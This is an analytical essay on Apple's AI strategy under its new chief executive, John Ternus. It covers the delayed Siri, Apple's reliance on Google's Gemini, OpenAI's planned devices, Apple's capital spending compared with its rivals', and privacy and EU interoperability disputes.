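Ternus told employees that Apple wouldn't ship technology for technology's sake, in remarks first reported by Mark Gurman of Bloomberg. PhoneArena thought this might be a subtle reference to the delayed Siri. Gurman was harsher about the September launch. According to Popa's summary, he wrote that Ternus had no choice but to call the iPhone the ideal AI device, because Apple had no revolutionary new mobile product to show instead. John Sculley, a former Apple chief executive, said that AI "has not been a particular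 strength" for the company (Rogelberg, 2025).

Ternus responded in the WIRED interview that he really likes where Apple is. MacRumors reported that Apple executives had called AI a "marathon, not a sprint" in April. A writer for 9to5Mac defended Apple more fully, arguing that plenty of companies ship new technology before asking whether it improves anything for the user, and that nobody outside Wall Street cares how many features carry an AI label. Apple has also done well by entering markets late before. TNW points out that the company didn't invent the MP3 player, the smartphone or the smartwatch.

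Apple's Photos app was already recognising beaches in 2016, so it would be unfair to say that Apple made up the principle as an excuse. But Apple's past success in entering markets late is a poor precedent for Siri. Apple announced the first iPhone less than six months before it went on sale, whereas people who bought an iPhone 16 for the new Siri waited two years for it.

Ternus doesn't seem content to wait. Levytam (2026), in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*, relayed a report that Ternus had pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI roadmap. The report came out about a week after the WIRED interview. His public answer may well be sincere, since he can like Apple's position and still want it to move faster, but it was incomplete. Levytam also wrote that Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri after the delay, was considering his future. If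 Rockwell left, a faster roadmap would be harder to carry out.

Apple's version should be clearly better than what rivals already offered if Apple was late because it was waiting until it could do the job well, and no better if it was simply behind. Reviews so far are mixed on whether Siri AI is clearly better. Whether Apple releases its next big AI upgrade on the date it gives will also help show which explanation is right.

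### Dependence on Google

Chow warned in TIME that Apple, without a leading model of its own, could be left behind. In DW's *Can new Apple CEO John Ternus fix the tech giant's AI woes?* (2026), Francisco Jeronimo, an analyst at the research firm IDC, said that Apple is used to controlling both the hardware and the software of its main products but doesn't control AI infrastructure in the same way. He thought Apple would still depend on someone else even if it built its own AI technology.

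Google is an awkward supplier for Apple because it also sells phones. TNW noted that Google put Gemini into the Pixel 11's operating system a few weeks before Siri got comparable models. A delay that short hardly matters, but a year-long one would, and Apple might be unable to prevent it, depending on what the unpublished contract requires.

TNW argued that Ternus, a hardware engineer, had answered a software problem with hardware. But it also offered a good reply, which is that Apple's advantage is easiest to defend in hardware, including chips, so building distinctive devices and licensing a frontier model for the assistant is "a rational division of labour". Ternus makes essentially the same argument. TNW added that Apple's own work on models is more substantial than Siri's troubles suggest. It still doubted whether Apple would give AI enough attention, because a company can make only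 so many bets at once and most of Apple's next ones are physical objects.

The reported price of about $1 billion a year also supports the reply. Apple's operations generated $117 billion in cash in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, according to its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. At that rate, they generate enough to cover the annual fee in a little over two days, so even a large price rise would do little harm. The greater danger is that Google might delay supplying its best models or refuse to supply them.

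The damage would depend on how easily Apple could replace Google. Models already on people's phones would keep working, because they run without contacting Google. AFM 3 Cloud Pro would be harder to move, since it depends on Google's data centres. Apple would also need another starting point for its next generation of models.

The best evidence would be if Apple switched to another company's models, or to its own, and users couldn't tell. Buying models from Google would then look much like buying memory chips. Until then, outsiders can track how long each new Gemini feature takes to reach the iPhone after it appears on a Pixel. A growing delay would support Jeronimo's concern.

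### OpenAI's planned devices

Ternus's faith in Apple's devices would be misplaced if a competitor sold one that people liked better, and OpenAI is trying to. In May 2025 it announced that it was buying io Products, a small hardware company founded by the iPhone's designer, Jony Ive, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that December that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sees Apple as his greatest long-term rival, ahead of Google. By then Ive had said that OpenAI's device could be ready within two years. In September 2026 Gurman thought OpenAI was close to launching a computer designed around AI.

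Jeronimo told DW that OpenAI's devices could completely disrupt the way people interact with technology, which he called "very, very risky" for Apple. Gene Munster, an investor who used to cover Apple as an analyst, similarly argued in *Can Apple’s incoming CEO bring back the product design mojo* (Herrera, 2026) that Apple has to reinvent itself or somebody will eventually produce something ten times better. The iPhone brings in 51% of Apple's revenue, so losing a tenth of iPhone sales would cost Apple about 5% of its total revenue.

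Joswiak replied publicly for Apple, saying it doesn't feel threatened. Three months earlier, on 10 July, Apple had sued two former employees, accusing them of taking trade secrets to OpenAI. One was Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. The lawsuit names io but not Ive. OpenAI said it had no interest in other companies' secrets, and its president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar answer in an interview covered in MacRumors' *OpenAI President on Apple Lawsuit* (2026). The case suggests that Apple takes OpenAI's hardware seriously, but it doesn't contradict Joswiak, because a company can sue to protect its secrets without feeling threatened.

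Apple's better reply is the number of its devices already in use, which Herrera puts at 2.5 billion. Carolina Milanesi, a longtime Apple analyst, told him that no consumer brand reaches more people through hardware. A newcomer has to persuade Apple's customers either to carry a second device or to give up a phone that is also their camera, map and wallet.

Apple is also preparing new devices, including smart glasses expected in 2027 and AirPods with cameras. Popa notes that they all depend on the iPhone and calls this a strategy for keeping the phone central. TNW argues that the glasses would prove Apple's strategy, because a display worn on the face is useless without an assistant worth talking to.

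Early sales of an OpenAI device won't show whether Ternus is right about the phone, since enthusiasts will buy almost anything new. How much the device's owners use their phones six months later would be more informative. If they use them about as much as before, the device is an accessory and Ternus is right, but if they leave their phones at home, he is wrong.

### Whether Apple spends too little

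Capital spending is what a company pays for lasting assets such as buildings and machines. The largest technology companies now spend much of it on data centres and AI chips. iClarified (2025) compared Apple's capital spending of $12.72 billion in its 2025 financial year with forecasts by Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta for calendar 2025. Microsoft spent $34.9 billion in the September quarter of 2025, according to MacDailyNews (2025). At that rate, it would spend about $140 billion in a year.

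| Company | Capital spending | Multiple of Apple's |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $12.7 billion (financial year 2025) | 1 |
| Meta | about $71 billion (2025 forecast) | 5.6 |
| Alphabet | about $92 billion (2025 forecast) | 7.2 |
| Amazon | $125 billion (2025 forecast) | 9.8 |
| Microsoft | about $140 billion (one quarter × 4) | 11.0 |

The gap grew in 2026. The headline of Molla's *Apple is the only Big Tech company whose capex declined last quarter* suggests that, early in the year, Apple was the only one of the five whose latest quarterly spending had fallen. Apple spent $6.8 billion in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, according to its filing, down 28% from $9.5 billion a year earlier. At that pace, it would spend about $9.1 billion over the full year. Amazon expected to spend $200 billion in 2026, and in July Alphabet raised its forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion.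 Each would spend about 22 times as much as Apple.

These ratios make Apple look more reluctant than it is. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out much of their computing power to other companies, which Apple doesn't do. Apple also uses some capacity of its own and some from other companies. Its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, told investors in October 2025 that he didn't see Apple moving away from this "hybrid model". When Apple rents a server, the owner usually reports the capital spending, so Alphabet's figure may include some of the machines that answer Siri requests.

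Apple has also increased its research budget. 9to5Mac reported that the company spent a record $11.73 billion on research and development in the quarter to June 2026, 32% more than a year earlier. In the first nine months of the financial year, it spent $34 billion on research and development, five times its capital spending. These figures cover everything Apple develops, including folding phones, so nobody outside the company can say how much went to AI.

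The title of Ioannou (2026), *While big tech burns cash on AI, Apple waits*, contrasts Apple's approach with its rivals' spending. Whether waiting is wise depends largely on whether models become interchangeable. Axios argued that if they do, Cook could look like a genius for not matching the AI companies' spending. If OpenAI, Anthropic or another AI company turns its work into a successful new hardware platform, people could fault him for not using Apple's money to secure a stronger position.

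A rough calculation shows how much the case for spending more depends on that uncertainty. Matching Meta's 2025 budget for five years would have cost Apple about $58 billion a year more than it actually spent, or $290 billion in all. Suppose falling behind in AI would cost Apple a quarter of its value of more than $4 trillion, or about $1 trillion. The extra spending would then be worthwhile only if it had at least a 29% chance of preventing that loss (290 / 1,000). To prevent it, AI would have to be a serious threat to Apple, and the money would have to buy a model good enough to remove the threat. Someone who thinks each of these is 50% likely would put the chance at 25% and narrowly advise against spending, but at 60% each the chance is 36%, which favors spending.

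Apple might also be unable to catch up quickly if its strategy proved wrong, because data centres and experienced research teams take years to build. If computing power became scarce, the companies that rent it out would probably serve their own products first. In Apple's defence, chips bought too early lose value fast, and Apple can use its cash for something else in the meantime.

Investors have become less patient with heavy spending. After their July results, Alphabet's shares fell by 7% and Meta's by 9% to 10%. A few days of trading are weak evidence about an investment that may take ten years to pay off, but they show that Apple's restraint has supporters. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush, however, said that Apple's success would depend on how it makes money from AI on its devices, according to DW's *Apple switches CEO* (2026). Herrera reports that Apple has already collected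 close to a billion dollars in App Store fees from AI companies, about as much as it reportedly pays Google in a year.

The price of Apple's next contract with Google would be good evidence of whether AI models are becoming interchangeable. If several companies compete to supply Apple and the price stays near $1 billion, Apple was right not to build its own model. If Google can demand ten times as much because no other company has a comparable model, Apple saved less by not building one than it seemed to.

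### Whether privacy rules shut out competitors

Tony Fadell, who is known as the father of the iPod and helped create the iPhone, thinks OpenAI needs its own hardware because of Apple's privacy restrictions. He told Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, that an AI gives better and faster answers when it has more context, such as where the user is and what is happening nearby. The iPhone has the sensors to collect that context, but Apple won't let OpenAI take the data out of the phone, so OpenAI has to duplicate the microphones, cameras and GPS in another device.

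Fadell expects a companion gadget that is basically a smartphone without a screen. It would connect to the owner's phone over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth and pass the data to AI agents in the cloud or in an app. He mentioned a pendant, a pen, a speaker and a phone as possible forms. He also thinks OpenAI wants to move simple tasks from its servers to people's devices, and may have trouble persuading Apple to let iPhones and Macs do that work.

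His account is partly speculation, and it overstates how closed the iPhone is. Any app can use the location, microphone or camera if the owner gives permission. Apple is much stricter about letting apps collect data continuously or read what is in other apps. According to Fortune's 2025 article, Altman also wants a new device because people can turn a phone off and because it can't scan the room around them, which a phone in a pocket couldn't do even if Apple changed its rules.

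Fadell's argument is strongest for personal context. Siri AI can search the user's messages to find out when their mother is landing, for example, while ChatGPT on the same iPhone can't do so by itself, and Apple decides who else may have that advantage. This makes the choice between assistants on an iPhone unequal, and Fadell argued in a July column that people's choice of assistant really matters (reported in Lovejoy, 2026, *Our choice of AI assistant really matters, says Tony Fadell*).

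Apple has serious security reasons for the difference. It can't inspect what happens to a message on OpenAI's servers. The user's consent doesn't fully solve this, because messages also contain other people's private information. A mother who tells her child about her bad knee, for example, hasn't agreed to share that with OpenAI. An assistant that can read mail and act in apps is also a target for prompt injection, so each additional assistant with that access gives attackers another way in.

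These are good reasons to set strict conditions, but they don't justify keeping competitors out permanently. Apple was willing to send personal data to Google's data centres once the servers there met its requirements. In principle, another AI company could run its assistant on servers that meet the same requirements, or entirely on the phone.

### The dispute over European interoperability rules

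The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to let other companies' products work with iPhone functions as effectively as Apple's own do. In March 2025 the European Commission specified what Apple must do for devices such as watches and headphones, including making them easier to pair with an iPhone and giving them access to its notifications. Apple challenged the decision in the EU's General Court later that year. It argued that other companies could demand data that Apple itself doesn't see, such as the content of people's notifications and a list of every Wi-Fi network they have joined.

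The outcome matters to OpenAI even though the March decision was not about chatbots. A gadget like the one Fadell describes would have to pair with an iPhone and send data through it, so its usefulness would depend on how far Apple has to open those connections. In the United States, Apple would have more freedom to set the terms.

The Act lets Apple take measures to protect the integrity of its system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, so much of the disagreement is about which restrictions security requires. Critics can argue that Apple invokes privacy whenever a competitor asks for access, to which Apple can reply that the Commission would make it responsible for the safety of data it no longer controls. Meanwhile, Europeans do not have Siri AI on their iPhones.

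Apple could settle much of the argument by publishing the conditions under which another company's assistant may use personal context, and by applying the same conditions to Siri AI. If a competitor met them and Apple still refused access, it would be hard to believe that privacy was the reason. If Apple offered fair terms and no competitor agreed to stop keeping users' data in exchange for access, Apple's security argument would look much stronger.
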